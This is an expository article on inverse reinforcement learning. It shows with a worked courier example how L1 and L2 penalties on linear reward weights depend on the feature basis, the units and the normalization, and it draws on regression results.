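# How regularized reward weights depend on the choice of features

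## Linear rewards, feature weights and norm penalties

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring which reward function a person's or machine's behaviour serves. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL is appealing partly because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A reward for matching the speed of the neighbouring car covers one aspect of a good merge, but the engineer still has to tune for the gaps in front and behind. Economists pursue the same aim under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete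 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields began separately but arrived at closely related formulas.

Many IRL methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from a state, action or outcome. Behaviour alone seldom determines the weights, so the methods add a rule for choosing among the candidates, often by taking the smallest weights or the ones with the most zeros. The weights selected this way depend on how the analyst expressed the features as well as on the behaviour.

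### A courier and two features

Take a courier who carries parcels across a city and has a choice of routes for each delivery. The analyst records two features of every route: the kilometres of quiet road on it, φ₁, and the number of parks it passes, φ₂. A linear reward is a reward function of the form

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ give the reward for one more quiet kilometre and one more park. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a route with three quiet kilometres and two parks earns a reward of 4. The particular list of features, units included, is the feature basis. Here it is (quiet kilometres, parks).

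Analysts rarely have the courier's policy, which is a complete rule giving the action the courier takes, or the probability of each action, in every situation. More often they have demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, such as the GPS trace of a morning's deliveries. They may instead have pairwise comparisons, which record, for example, that the courier took route A when route B was also available. Features add up along a trip, so the reward is linear in the features for whole routes as well as for single steps.

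Linear rewards have long been used in the field. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert driver tries to optimize an unknown linear combination of known features, and warned that they could not guarantee recovering the driver's true reward. Arora and Doshi describe an early success that used 24 features to capture how an expert pilot flies a model helicopter. For route choice, Rawat and Rust report that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They report that the function reflected trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

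People do not choose the same way every time, so the analyst needs a model that turns rewards into probabilities. The usual one for two options is the logit model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δφ)),

where Δφ is the features of A minus the features of B. If the two routes earn equal reward, w·Δφ is 0 and the courier picks each half the time. A difference of 2 gives A a probability of about 88%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%. Put the other way round, w·Δφ is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

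Rawat and Rust trace the formula's derivation to work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973. Suppose that on each occasion every route carries an extra random bonus that the courier knows and the analyst does not, such as a friend living on one street or a bakery being open on another. The courier always takes the route with the highest total. If the bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the courier's choices appear to the analyst with exactly the logit probabilities. Doubling both the weights and the bonuses doesn't change how often the courier takes each route, so analysts set the spread of the bonuses to 1 and measure the weights in that unit.

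### Why behaviour leaves many weights open

Features that always vary together are one cause. Suppose the parks in the courier's district lie along the quiet roads, so that a route with one extra park always has two extra quiet kilometres. Every comparison then has Δφ = (2, 1), or some multiple of it. If the courier takes A over B 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, and the analyst learns only that 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) all satisfy this equation, and so do (3, −4), which describe a courier who loves quiet and dislikes parks. The consistent weights are all the weight vectors that explain the observed behaviour equally well. In this example they form a straight line. Another thousand deliveries in the same district would give a more precise estimate of the number on the right of the equation, but would not show which point on the line is correct.

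The other cause is that optimal behaviour constrains the weights only through inequalities. If a courier who never errs takes A over B, we learn that w·Δφ is at least zero, but not how far above zero it is. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the geometry of these inequalities for a full policy over a finite set of states. Each pair of a state and an action not taken there gives one inequality that the rewards must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every policy optimal. If any reward makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only by a scale factor are counted as the same.

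The consistent weights all predict the same behaviour in the old district, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards which explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting. Suppose that in a new district, route C has one more quiet kilometre than route D, while D passes two more parks. The probability that the courier takes C is 73% under the weights (1, 0), 50% under (0.8, 0.4) and about 2% under (0, 2).

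### Penalties on the size of the weights

The standard way to choose is to minimize a penalized objective:

misfit(w) + λ × size(w).

The misfit measures how badly the weights explain the record. For the logit model it is typically the average of −log P over the choices the courier made, so improbable choices add a lot to the misfit. The analyst sets a positive coefficient λ, which determines how much misfit to accept in return for smaller weights.

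"Size" has two common meanings. The L1 penalty uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂|. The L2 penalty uses the sum of squared weights, w₁² + w₂², which is the square of the L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length). Some methods add both, a combination that statisticians call the elastic net. The two penalties favour different weights on the courier's line of consistent weights. The vector (1, 0) has a size of 1 under both penalties, while (0.8, 0.4) has a size of 1.2 under L1 and 0.8 under L2. The L1 penalty therefore favours (1, 0), and the L2 penalty favours (0.8, 0.4).

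The smallest vector on the line is (1, 0) by the L1 measure and (0.8, 0.4) by the L2 measure. Moving a small amount of weight, t, onto parks from (1, 0) requires taking t/2 off the quiet kilometres to keep the fit unchanged. The sum of absolute weights then rises from 1 to 1 + t/2, so the L1 solution keeps the parks weight at exactly zero. The sum of squares goes from 1 to 1 − t + 1.25t², which falls at first and is lowest at t = 0.4, so the L2 solution gives parks some weight.

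L1 and L2 penalties differ in how steeply they rise near zero. The absolute value |w| has a slope of magnitude 1 however small the weight is, so under an L1 penalty a weight becomes non-zero only if changing it reduces the misfit by more than λ per unit. The square w² is almost flat near zero, so under an L2 penalty a small weight adds almost no penalty, and any feature that helps the fit at all gets some weight. L1 solutions therefore tend to be sparse, with few non-zero weights in the given feature basis, while L2 solutions spread weight over features that vary together.

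When λ is above zero, the penalty also makes the fit slightly worse. The following weights minimize the penalized objective for the courier when every recorded comparison has Δφ = (2, 1) and the courier picks A 88% of the time, the frequency given by the logit model.

| λ | Weights under L1 (quiet km, parks) | Weights under L2 (quiet km, parks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0.80, 0) | (0.61, 0.30) |
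| 0.01 | (0.98, 0) | (0.77, 0.39) |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0) | (0.80, 0.40) |

As λ shrinks, the weights approach the smallest vector on the line. This is the minimum-norm solution, the consistent weight vector with the smallest L1 or L2 norm. The convergence holds well beyond the example. Let w* be the minimum-norm solution and let w(λ) minimize the penalized objective. The objective is no higher at w(λ) than at w*, and no vector has a lower misfit than w*, so w(λ) cannot be larger than w*. The same comparison shows that the misfit of w(λ) exceeds the lowest possible misfit by at most λ times the size of w*, which goes to zero with λ. In the limit, the weights therefore fit as well as any weights can and are no larger than w*.

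Even a tiny penalty has a large effect when different weights fit the data equally well. Cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changes how well the courier's weights fit, and it doesn't change the choice between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), which depends only on the form of the penalty.

The L1 minimum may not be unique. If each park had come with one quiet kilometre instead of two, every nonnegative split of the weight between the two features would have had the same L1 size. If the courier had taken A every time, the logit misfit would have no minimum, because larger weights would always make the record slightly more probable. The penalty would then also keep the weights finite. Methods that assume perfect choices often handle this by requiring a fixed margin, for instance w·Δφ ≥ 1, and finding the smallest weights that achieve it. For the courier that gives (0.5, 0) under L1 and (0.4, 0.2) under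 L2, the same directions as before.

### Three methods that use such penalties

The practice dates back to the start of the modern field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the large set of rewards that fit any given policy as a key problem and proposed heuristics for picking one. Their method is a linear programme, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The constraints require the observed policy to be optimal and cap the reward in any state. The objective, as Komanduru and Honorio restate it, sums the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best one over all states, then subtracts λ‖R‖₁, where R lists the reward in each state. The L1 penalty here applies to the reward values themselves, which are also feature weights if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.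 Because the constraints already enforce a perfect fit, λ trades the size of the reward against the value gap rather than against misfit.

The penalty was meant to keep the reward simple. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, gives an intuition familiar from supervised learning, that small rewards make for a simpler function and the L1 norm encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states. Raising λ makes the inferred reward simpler. Komanduru and Honorio give a more practical explanation. They say Ng and Russell chose the gap and the sparseness term so that the linear programme would have a unique solution. Both accounts are plausible, but neither rests on evidence that the rewards of real people or animals are zero almost everywhere.

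Komanduru and Honorio dropped the sum of gaps and searched for the reward vector with the smallest L1 norm that satisfies every optimality inequality by a margin of at least 1. Their method is a version of the support-vector machine, a standard classifier that separates groups of points by a margin. The penalty again applies to the reward in each state, and the result is a minimum-norm solution in the strict sense, with no λ to set.

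Komanduru and Honorio give two reasons for preferring a reward with a small L1 norm. The first is that it tends to be sparse, and so simpler. The second, more substantial reason is statistical. An analyst usually has to estimate from data how likely each action is to lead to each state, and errors in those estimates shift the inequalities. If no coefficient in an inequality is off by more than ε, the whole inequality is off by at most ε‖R‖₁. A reward with a small L1 norm therefore keeps the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities even when the estimates are rough. They use this to show that, for a problem with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough, provided that some reward makes the observed policy strictly best.

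They also tested the method on randomly generated problems, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each. A trial succeeded if the inferred reward made the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities. Once the number of samples passed the theoretical threshold, their method succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's linear programme succeeded far less often. This is a fair test of whether a reward reproduces behaviour, but it cannot single out one reward, since any consistent reward would pass.

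In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) penalize changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. They infer the cost function behind a demonstrated movement, where cost is reward with the sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the goal, effort and closeness to obstacles, with no negative weights, and the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost. The method starts from small equal weights and improves them step by step. Each step minimizes a misfit plus λ|Δw| + (β/2)‖Δw‖₂², where Δw is the change in the weights at that step. Mehrdad et al. say they aim to lower the magnitude of the weights and favour sparsity, so that the most important features change weight first "instead of all at the same time". They add that regularization helps when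 features conflict.

Sparse steps can still add up to a result that isn't sparse, since a dozen steps that each change one weight can change a dozen different weights. It is also doubtful that the L1 term produced much sparsity at the settings used. In the tests with a simulated point mass, λ was one millionth and β was one hundredth. At those values the squared term outweighs the L1 term for any change larger than 0.0002, and a weight stays exactly the same only if changing it would alter the misfit by less than a millionth per unit.

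Mehrdad and colleagues switched parts of the algorithm on and off in a test with four obstacles. Adding the penalties improved the trajectories, though several still hit obstacles, and the full algorithm did best. For a simulated robot arm with 37 features, they limited each weight to between 0 and 1 and left the penalties out. The arm avoided obstacles in a new arrangement where the original, hand-tuned cost function failed. They suggest that small steps may lead to smaller and better balanced weights, but present this as a hypothesis that needs further work.

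## How a change of features changes the penalty

In the courier's first district, the choice between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) depended on the form of the penalty and on the analyst's earlier decision to record quiet road in kilometres and parks as a count. A different list of features can describe the same routes and express the same rewards. Switching to it leaves the fit to the courier's choices unchanged but changes the size of the weights that express a given reward, so a different reward may have the smallest penalty.

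### The transformation law

The old features form a column φ, and the new ones are φ′ = Aφ, where A is a square matrix of fixed numbers. The change is a reparametrization if A is invertible, meaning that the analyst can recover the old features by φ = A⁻¹φ′. Switching from kilometres to metres is one example, and replacing two features with their sum and difference is another. Ham and Rothman (2023), in *Fitted value shrinkage*, point to a less obvious case, variables with three or more categories, which analysts have to code before they can use them. An analyst who codes road type, for example, relative to one reference category and then switches to another has changed A.

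Substituting φ = A⁻¹φ′ into the reward gives

r = wᵀφ = wᵀA⁻¹φ′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀφ′,

where the superscript T turns columns into rows and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. In the new basis, the same reward therefore has the weights

w′ = A⁻ᵀw.

Weights scale inversely with features. The number of metres in a distance is a thousand times the number of kilometres, so the reward per metre is a thousandth of the reward per kilometre.

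The misfit depends on the weights only through the scores w·Δφ, which do not change because w′·Δφ′ = wᵀA⁻¹AΔφ = w·Δφ. A fit without a penalty therefore gives the same reward in every basis, provided the data determine a unique reward. Similarly, Ham and Rothman show that in linear regression, an invertible change of features never changes the least-squares predictions for the observed cases, but it can change the predictions of ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) and the lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty).

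The penalty is the part of the objective that changes. The squared L2 norm of the new weights is

‖w′‖² = wᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀw = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w.

Fitting in the new basis with an ordinary L2 penalty is therefore equivalent to fitting in the old basis with the penalty wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w, which can penalize some features' weights, or some combinations of weights, more heavily than others. The L1 penalty likewise becomes ‖A⁻ᵀw‖₁. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, calls it an "obvious problem" with ridge regression that the coefficients depend on the scale of the features while the penalty applies equally to every coefficient.

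With two features, weight vectors of equal L2 norm in the old basis lie on a circle around zero. Vectors whose new weights have equal L2 norm lie on an ellipse when drawn in the old coordinates. The minimum-norm solution is the point where a growing circle or ellipse first touches the line of consistent weights, and the two shapes usually touch it at different points. For L1, a diamond replaces the circle and a parallelogram replaces the ellipse. Each corner of the parallelogram is a reward that uses only one new feature.

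### A district with two parks per quiet kilometre

From here on, the courier works in a different district. Every recorded pair of routes differs in the proportion of one quiet kilometre to two parks, and for simplicity every difference is exactly Δφ = (1, 2). The courier takes the quieter, greener route 99.3% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 5. The record therefore fixes

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

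and nothing more.

The shortest vector with a given score on Δφ points in the direction of Δφ, since any component at right angles to it adds length without changing the score. The L2 solution is therefore (1, 2), with a sum of squares of 5. The L1 solution puts all the weight on parks, because a unit of weight there adds 2 to the score, while a unit on quiet kilometres adds only 1. This solution is (0, 2.5), with an L1 size of 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2).

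Suppose the courier faces a choice that is not in the record, between two routes where the first has one more quiet kilometre and one fewer park than the second, so Δφ = (1, −1). The difference in score is −1 under the L2 weights and −2.5 under the L1 weights. The second route scores higher under both, but the logit model gives the courier about a 27% chance of taking the first route under the L2 weights and about 8% under the L1 weights.

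The agreement between the two penalties is not evidence about the courier's preferences. The weights (3, 1) fit the record just as well, and under those weights the test choice scores +2, so the courier would take the quieter route 88% of the time. Along the line of weights that fit the record, the test score is 5 − 3w₂. It is positive if a park's weight, w₂, is less than 5/3 and negative if it is more, and the record does not determine which is true.

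The transformation law shows what the L2 penalty does with this example in any other basis. The new weights point along the new feature difference AΔφ, for the reason just given. In terms of the old features, they are

w = 5AᵀAΔφ / ‖AΔφ‖².

By choosing A, an analyst can make AᵀAΔφ point in any direction at less than a right angle to Δφ. All the consistent weights lie in such directions because their score on Δφ is positive, so every point on the line, including (3, 1), is the L2 minimum-norm solution in some feature basis. The same is true of L1. If an analyst records a consistent reward as a feature, alongside another feature that varies less across the observed pairs, the L1 solution is that reward with a single non-zero weight. Choosing the smallest consistent weights therefore rules out no reward that fits the data until someone fixes the basis. Changing the units of features, copying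 them or mixing them can each change the solution.

### Changes of features that leave the answer alone

Some changes of basis are harmless if the analyst can adjust λ afterwards. Multiplying every feature by 10 divides every weight by 10. The L1 penalty then falls by a factor of 10 and the L2 penalty by a factor of 100, so raising λ by the corresponding factor restores the original objective.

For L2, the harmless changes are exactly the multiples of rotations and reflections. The matrices for rotations and reflections are called orthogonal and satisfy QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If A = cQ, then AᵀA = c²I and the new penalty is ‖w‖²/c². Setting λ′ = c²λ restores the old objective, and so the old reward. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves this for rotations in the logit model. Rotating the features and weights together changes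 neither the choice probabilities nor the sum of squared weights, so rotating the data rotates the best weights in the same way.

Any other change of features can alter the reward that L2 produces. If AᵀA is not a multiple of the identity, it changes the direction of some vector x, because a matrix that keeps the direction of every vector must stretch them all equally. Suppose every pair of routes in the record differs by x and the courier prefers one side. The L2 weights fitted in the old basis then point along x, while those fitted in the new basis point along AᵀAx once translated back. Adjusting λ changes only the lengths of these vectors, so no value of λ makes the two rewards agree.

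The L1 penalty has far fewer harmless changes, namely the multiples of signed permutations, which reorder the features and flip the signs of some of them. With two features, there are only eight signed permutations, whereas a rotation can take any angle. The difference arises because the L1 diamond has corners, all of them on the axes, and a circle has none. A linear map that carries the diamond onto itself must carry corners to corners, and therefore axes to axes.

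The blog post *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* gives an algebraic proof, and a reader's comment corrects one step of it. If a matrix preserves the L1 norm, each of its columns has norm 1, because the columns are the images of the axis vectors. The sum and the difference of two axis vectors both have norm 2, so the sum and the difference of the corresponding columns must too. If both columns had a non-zero entry in the same row, those entries would partly cancel in either the sum or the difference, and that norm would fall below 2. So no two columns can have non-zero entries in the same row. Since the matrix is square, each column has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Any matrix that is not a multiple of one of these changes the shape of the diamond, so some set of comparisons leads to a different reward.

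L2-penalized regression gives the same predictions however the features are rotated, so it cannot take advantage of cases where only a few of the analyst's features matter. Ng tested this with simulated data in which one feature determined the odds and the others were irrelevant. With 100 training examples and 1,000 features, L1-penalized logistic regression had very low error, while the L2 version's error was close to 50%, no better than guessing. He also proved that the number of examples L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. In the worst case, any rotation-invariant method needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

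In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap when there are more examples than features. With d features, of which s matter, and n observed choices, the excess error of any rotation-invariant method is at least of order (d − 1)/n. A simple method biased towards sparse weights achieves s log(d)/n. If one feature in 1,000 matters, these rates are 999/n and about 7/n, ignoring constants.

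The L1 penalty's dependence on the basis also makes it useful. The penalty performs well if the true weights are sparse in the features the analyst chose. Ng and Ghosh et al. built their simulations and theorems around targets with this property. Whether a courier's weights are sparse in the basis (quiet kilometres, parks) depends on the courier's actual preferences.

### Breaking ties and shrinking

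A penalty selects among weights that fit the data equally well, and it pulls weights that the data do identify closer to zero. Both effects depend on the feature basis, but they respond very differently to the penalty strength λ and to more data.

The penalty still breaks ties however small λ becomes, as it did in the courier's first district. Outside IRL, *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves the same result for a model with latent factors (variables the analyst infers rather than observes), where many parameter settings give identical predictions.

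Shrinkage fades as λ falls or as data accumulate. Ding's analysis of ridge regression shows how. He splits the weights into components along perpendicular directions in feature space and finds that the penalty multiplies each component of the least-squares solution by

d² / (d² + λ),

where d² is the sum, over all the data, of the squared feature values along that direction. Data that vary in a direction keep adding to its d², so with λ fixed the factor approaches 1. In a direction where the features never vary, d² stays at zero for ever. The data then contribute nothing, and the ridge solution sets that component to zero at every positive λ.

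The courier example shows both effects at once. For simplicity, suppose the analyst measures the log-odds directly for each of n pairs, always getting 5, and minimizes the sum of squared errors plus an L2 penalty with λ = 10. A second analyst does the same but records quiet road in units of about 408 metres, chosen so that the L2 minimum-norm solution is (3, 1) in the original features. Each pair adds 5, the squared length of (1, 2), to d² in the kilometre basis and 10 in the 408-metre basis.

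| Number of pairs | Observed pair, km basis | Observed pair, 408 m basis | Test choice, km basis | Test choice, 408 m basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.50 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 4.55 | −0.83 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4.90 | 4.95 | −0.98 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

On the kind of pair the courier faced, the analysts' scores differ by 0.83 at first and by less than 0.01 after a thousand pairs. On the test choice, the difference grows from 1.33 to 3. Shrinkage initially kept both scores close to zero, so the full disagreement about the test choice appears only as the shrinkage fades.

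These figures treat the misfit as a sum over the recorded pairs. If the analyst uses the average misfit instead, a fixed λ shrinks the weights by the same amount however many pairs are recorded, so the disagreement in identified directions vanishes only if λ falls towards zero as the record grows. Testing on held-out data cannot settle which basis to use. Ng set aside 30% of his data to choose the strength of the penalty, and this kind of procedure corrects for a common scale factor. But held-out choices from the courier's district also differ in the proportion (1, 2), so in the limit of small λ both analysts predict them equally well.

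Real features rarely vary in exact proportion, and when they don't, a direction that would have been unidentified is weakly identified instead. Suppose that half of the pairs differ by (1, 2) and the other half by (1, 2.1). These give two independent equations, which determine both weights. Along the direction of most variation, each pair adds about 5.2 to d², so with λ = 10 the shrinkage factor reaches one half after two pairs. Along the perpendicular direction, each pair adds only about 0.0005, and the factor reaches one half after some 21,000 pairs, or almost three years of data from a courier who makes twenty recorded choices a day. Until then, the choice of basis strongly affects any prediction that depends on that direction, including the prediction for the test choice.

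A pair that differs by (1, −1), or by almost anything else that isn't close to a multiple of (1, 2), helps much faster because it gives the analyst a second equation that strongly constrains the weights. In general, the comparisons have to vary in as many independent directions as there are features (full column rank). Ghosh and colleagues show that under this condition, given more comparisons than features and the true choice probabilities, the unpenalized logit misfit has a single minimum, at the true weights. With actual choices in place of probabilities, sampling noise moves the minimum away from the true weights, but it is still unique unless some weight vector separates the choices perfectly. In their model, the probability of such a separation falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

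For sequences of decisions, the test is harder to pass because the analyst must also infer how much the person values future situations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for two people who share a reward but act in different environments. The unknowns are the d feature weights and the long-run value of each situation for each person. The algorithm stacks the equations that link these unknowns to the two policies and computes the rank of the resulting matrix. If the rank equals the number of unknowns, the behaviour determines the weights. An invertible change of features does not affect the rank, so analysts who use different bases will agree on whether the weights are identified. If the weights are not identified, the analysts' penalties may lead them to different weights.

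### Other reasons why inferred rewards differ

The effect of the basis is easy to confuse with other problems in IRL, partly because several of them can occur in the same study.

Some changes to the reward itself leave optimal behaviour as it was. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through the best-known family, called potential shaping. Take any function h of the courier's location s, and define

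r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − βE[h(s′)],

where a is the action, s′ is the next location, E is the expected value and β, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come one step later. Over a long trip, the added terms cancel except for h at the starting point. Every plan from the same start gains the same amount, so the courier has no reason to change plans. Kang sets out the theorem that two rewards produce the same logit-type policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by such a term, "regardless of how rich the data is". For rewards that depend only on the state, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which a single reward, up to an added constant, explains the behaviour.

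Shaping changes the reward function, so the same steps receive different rewards, whereas a reparametrization only writes the same function differently. Shaped rewards also lead to the same optimal behaviour in the environment where the analyst observed the courier, while (1, 2) and (3, 1) lead to different choices in a situation that could arise in the same city. The two problems occur together if the features can express a shaping term. More behaviour from that environment then cannot identify the weights along some direction, and a norm penalty selects a value in a way that depends on the basis. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states a condition that excludes this case: the rewards that the features can express must have only zero in common with the shaping terms and the safety constraints combined.

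Economists usually deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one action in each state by convention, typically at zero. Kang describes the standard example, in which a bus company decides when to replace engines and the analyst specifies the payoff from replacement instead of estimating it. This convention sets values of the reward function, so it means the same thing in every feature basis, unlike a rule about the size of the weights.

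Noise can also make weights unstable. Ding explains that least-squares estimates become unstable when features are highly correlated. If an analyst fits the earlier pairs, which differ by (1, 2) and (1, 2.1), without a penalty, log-odds of 5 and 5.1 give weights of (3, 1). If the second log-odds value is 5.2 instead, the weights are (1, 2), and the score on the test choice flips from +2 to −1. Log-odds of 5.1 and 5.2 correspond to choice rates of 99.39% and 99.45%, which even ten thousand observations could easily fail to distinguish. The weights differ here because the data differ. Refitting the same data in another basis without a penalty gives the same reward, and enough data removes the instability. Analysts often add a penalty to stabilize such estimates. The penalty does so, but it also makes the values they settle around depend on the basis.

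Finally, the feature list may be unable to express what the person cares about. Suppose the courier mainly wants to avoid hills, but the analyst recorded no feature for them. No weights on quiet kilometres and parks can give the true reward. An invertible change of features doesn't help, because it leaves the set of expressible rewards unchanged. If parks in this city tend to lie on high ground, the weight on parks will partly reflect the courier's dislike of hills. Data from more deliveries of the same kind will make the estimate of that misleading weight more precise. The guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a linear score in the given features generated the choices. The remedy is to record how much each route climbs, which changes the model itself by enlarging the set of possible rewards.

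## Changing the units of a feature

The courier's analyst recorded quiet road in kilometres. A second analyst, working from a map with a 100-metre grid, might count quiet stretches of 100 m instead. Every entry for quiet road is then ten times larger while the parks stay as they were, so each recorded pair of routes differs by (10, 2) rather than (1, 2). The record now fixes

10w₁′ + 2w₂′ = 5,

where w₁′ is the reward per 100 m of quiet road and w₂′ is the reward per park.

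The L2 minimum-norm solution points along (10, 2) and is about (0.481, 0.096). Multiplying the first weight by ten gives the reward per kilometre, so in the original units the weights are about (4.81, 0.10), whereas the first analyst found (1, 2). L1 now puts all the weight on quiet road, because a unit of weight there adds 10 to the score and a unit on parks adds only 2. The L1 solution is therefore (0.5, 0), or (5, 0) in the original units, and the second analyst concludes that only quiet matters to the courier. The first analyst, using kilometres, got (0, 2.5) from the same deliveries and would conclude that only parks matter.

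When quiet road is measured in kilometres, the test choice (one more quiet kilometre, one park fewer) scores −1 under L2 and −2.5 under L1, so the model predicts a likely refusal under both penalties. With 100-metre units, the same choice scores 4.71 under L2 and 5 under L1, and the model predicts that the courier will accept about 99% of the time in both cases.

This happens because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to give the same reward, and smaller weights are penalized less. A reward of 1 per quiet kilometre adds 1 to the L1 penalty if the feature counts kilometres, but only 0.1 if it counts stretches of 100 m. In terms of the original weights, the L1 penalty with the 100 m unit is |w₁|/10 + |w₂| and the L2 penalty is w₁²/100 + w₂². The penalty on parks is unchanged, so relative to the penalty on quiet road it is ten times as heavy under L1 and a hundred times as heavy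 under L2.

If one kilometre equals k units, the L2 weights in the original units are (5k², 10)/(k² + 4), and the test choice scores 5(k² − 2)/(k² + 4).

| Unit of quiet road | L2 weights (per km, per park) | L2 test score | L1 weights (per km, per park) | L1 test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mile | (0.44, 2.28) | −1.84 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| 1 km | (1, 2) | −1 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| 600 m | (2.05, 1.48) | 0.57 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
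| 100 m | (4.81, 0.10) | 4.71 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| 1 m | (5.00, 0.00) | 5.00 | (5, 0) | 5 |

As the unit shrinks, the L2 weights shift gradually from parks to quiet road, and the predicted choice flips at a unit of about 707 m. The L1 weights jump from one end of the line to the other at 500 m. Miles, kilometres and metres are all common units, and they alone cover almost the whole range of answers.

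### The same effect in regression

Statisticians have long known about this effect, and the lecture slides *Lasso vs. Ridge*, from Introduction to Machine Learning, demonstrate it with simulated data. The outcome is a weighted sum of five features plus noise, with true weights of 1 to 5. Under least squares, converting the fifth feature from metres to centimetres reduces its weight from 5.205 to 0.052 and leaves the other four weights and the mean squared error (0.812) unchanged. Under ridge regression with λ = 10, the same conversion changes the fifth weight from 4.636 per metre to 0.051 per centimetre. That is about 5.1 per metre, so the conversion undoes most of that weight's shrinkage. The other weights also rise, the first from 0.709 to 0.802, and the mean squared error falls from 1.366 to 1.08.

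With λ fixed, as in this example, the other weights change only because the features are somewhat correlated in the sample. If the features were uncorrelated, each ridge weight would depend only on its own feature. The slides say the other weights can grow because the fifth takes up less of the total allowed size, which is right if the analyst caps that total instead of fixing λ. The error falls because the penalty on one weight has almost vanished, which is not a reason to prefer centimetres. Least squares, which has no penalty, fits even better.

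According to the slides, an analyst using the lasso with highly correlated features could "arbitrarily force a feature out of the model through a unit change". The courier's parks are an example of this.

Analysts usually respond by normalizing, which means shifting and rescaling each feature before the fit. This can be done in several ways, and Larsson and Wallin (2025) examined how much the choice matters in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*. They fitted the lasso to four public datasets after standardization and again after max-abs normalization, which divides each feature by its largest absolute value. They chose the penalty strength by cross-validation on half of the data. The table lists the five largest weights under standardization, in the features' original units, and the same features' weights under max-abs.

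| Dataset | Standardization | Max-abs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House prices around Boston | −0.63, −1.4, 0.27, −0.99, 2.8 | −0.68, −0.78, 0, −0.34, 3.1 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0.54, 0.33, −0.39, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.52, −0.51, 0.32, 0.23 |
| How well triazine molecules inhibit an enzyme | 0.17, 0.069, 0.028, 0.071, 0.029 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Category of a web page | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.4, 1.7 | 0, 0.78, 0.63, 0.080, 0 |

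The two analyses give similar results for the income data. For the triazines, however, the five features that rank highest after standardization all get a weight of zero after max-abs scaling. Some of this difference may come from the penalty strength, which cross-validation can set differently in the two fits, rather than directly from the scaling. Either way, the choice of scaling changes which features appear to matter. If these were reward features, a claim about what a person cares about most would depend on a preprocessing step that many papers mention only briefly.

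### Rare yes-or-no features

The choice of units is less obvious when a feature is a yes-or-no event, such as running a red light, than when it is a distance. But if the analyst codes the event as 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, every difference between routes in that feature doubles and the weight halves, just as with a change of units. Larsson and Wallin concentrate on such binary features, and their results are directly relevant to reward learning.

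Let q be the share of cases in which the feature equals 1. Its variance is v = q − q², which is largest, at 0.25, when half of the cases are ones, and close to zero when ones are very rare or very common. The analyst centres the feature and divides it by some number s. For uncorrelated features and noise-free data, the formula that Larsson and Wallin derive gives a feature with a positive true weight β, after conversion to the original units, an estimated weight of

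- β − λs/(nv) under L1, or zero if that is negative;
- β/(1 + λs²/(nv)) under L2.

Here n is the number of cases. The product nv measures how much information the data provide about the weight, and in both formulas a larger nv reduces the penalty's effect. A rare feature has a small nv, so the penalty shrinks its weight more.

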